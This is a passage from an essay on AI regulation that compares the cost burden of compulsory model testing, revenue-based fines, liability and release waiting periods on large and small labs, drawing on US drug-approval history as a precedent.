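Compulsory tests favour large labs because a test costs about the same however many customers a model has. For each model, the $8 million set of tests would cost Anthropic about 0.01% of its yearly revenue. A lab just above California's revenue threshold would pay 1.6%, and a start-up with $20 million in revenue would pay 40%.

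Thresholds based on computation have a similar effect. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations on the H800 chips described earlier costs about $225 million, so the tests would add less than 4%. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $22 million, and the same tests would add more than a third. European regulators don't require these particular tests, but their threshold of 10²⁵ makes it important to accept cheaper tests for less capable models. Regulators could also pay for shared tests, since most of the cost comes from building them.

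Fines based on revenue avoid this bias but weigh more on labs with low margins. A fine of 3% of revenue would take about 3.5% of Anthropic's gross profit at its margin in the first half of 2026, compared with 7% of OpenAI's at its 2025 margin. Liability, by contrast, has the least effect on labs with few assets. It works well for safeguards that add to the cost of every request, such as filters, because a lab can compare their cost with the damages they prevent. For rare disasters, a lab that rents its plant and has little cash needs compulsory tests or insurance, because the threat of a lawsuit has little effect on it.

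Waiting periods address the race to release most directly, because they apply to every lab. But a fixed wait delays a lab by the same amount whether its tests are careful or careless, so it works best alongside rules about what labs must do during the wait.

The US government has moved some way towards requiring labs to wait before releasing models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Holding back a finished model for all 30 days would cost a lab about $470 million by the earlier estimate, but much less if the government tested the model while the lab was still testing it. The order says it does not create a licence, but the forced withdrawal of Fable 5 that month gave labs a strong reason to cooperate. An analysis in Lawfare in October called the result a licensing system in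 practice.

### Drug approval as a precedent

Drug regulation shows the benefits and drawbacks of compulsory testing. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The company had not tested the medicine for safety, and no law required it to. The government's legal case rested on the word "elixir" on the label, which falsely implied that the medicine contained alcohol. In 1938, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and in 1962 it required evidence that they worked.

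Because every drug company has to pass the trials, none can gain customers by skipping them. But the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law that made the trials compulsory had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though other economists attribute part of the fall to different causes.

Since 1984, American law has compensated drug companies for waiting by letting them recover up to five years of patent life lost to trials and government review. AI labs have no such patents to extend. The usual target for a standard drug review is ten months after the FDA accepts the application, but GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months. A lab could accept a review that long only if its rivals had to wait as well, including those abroad and those that release open weights. A review of a few weeks, limited to the most capable models, would be much easier to enforce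 and would still give outside testers more time than many of them get now.
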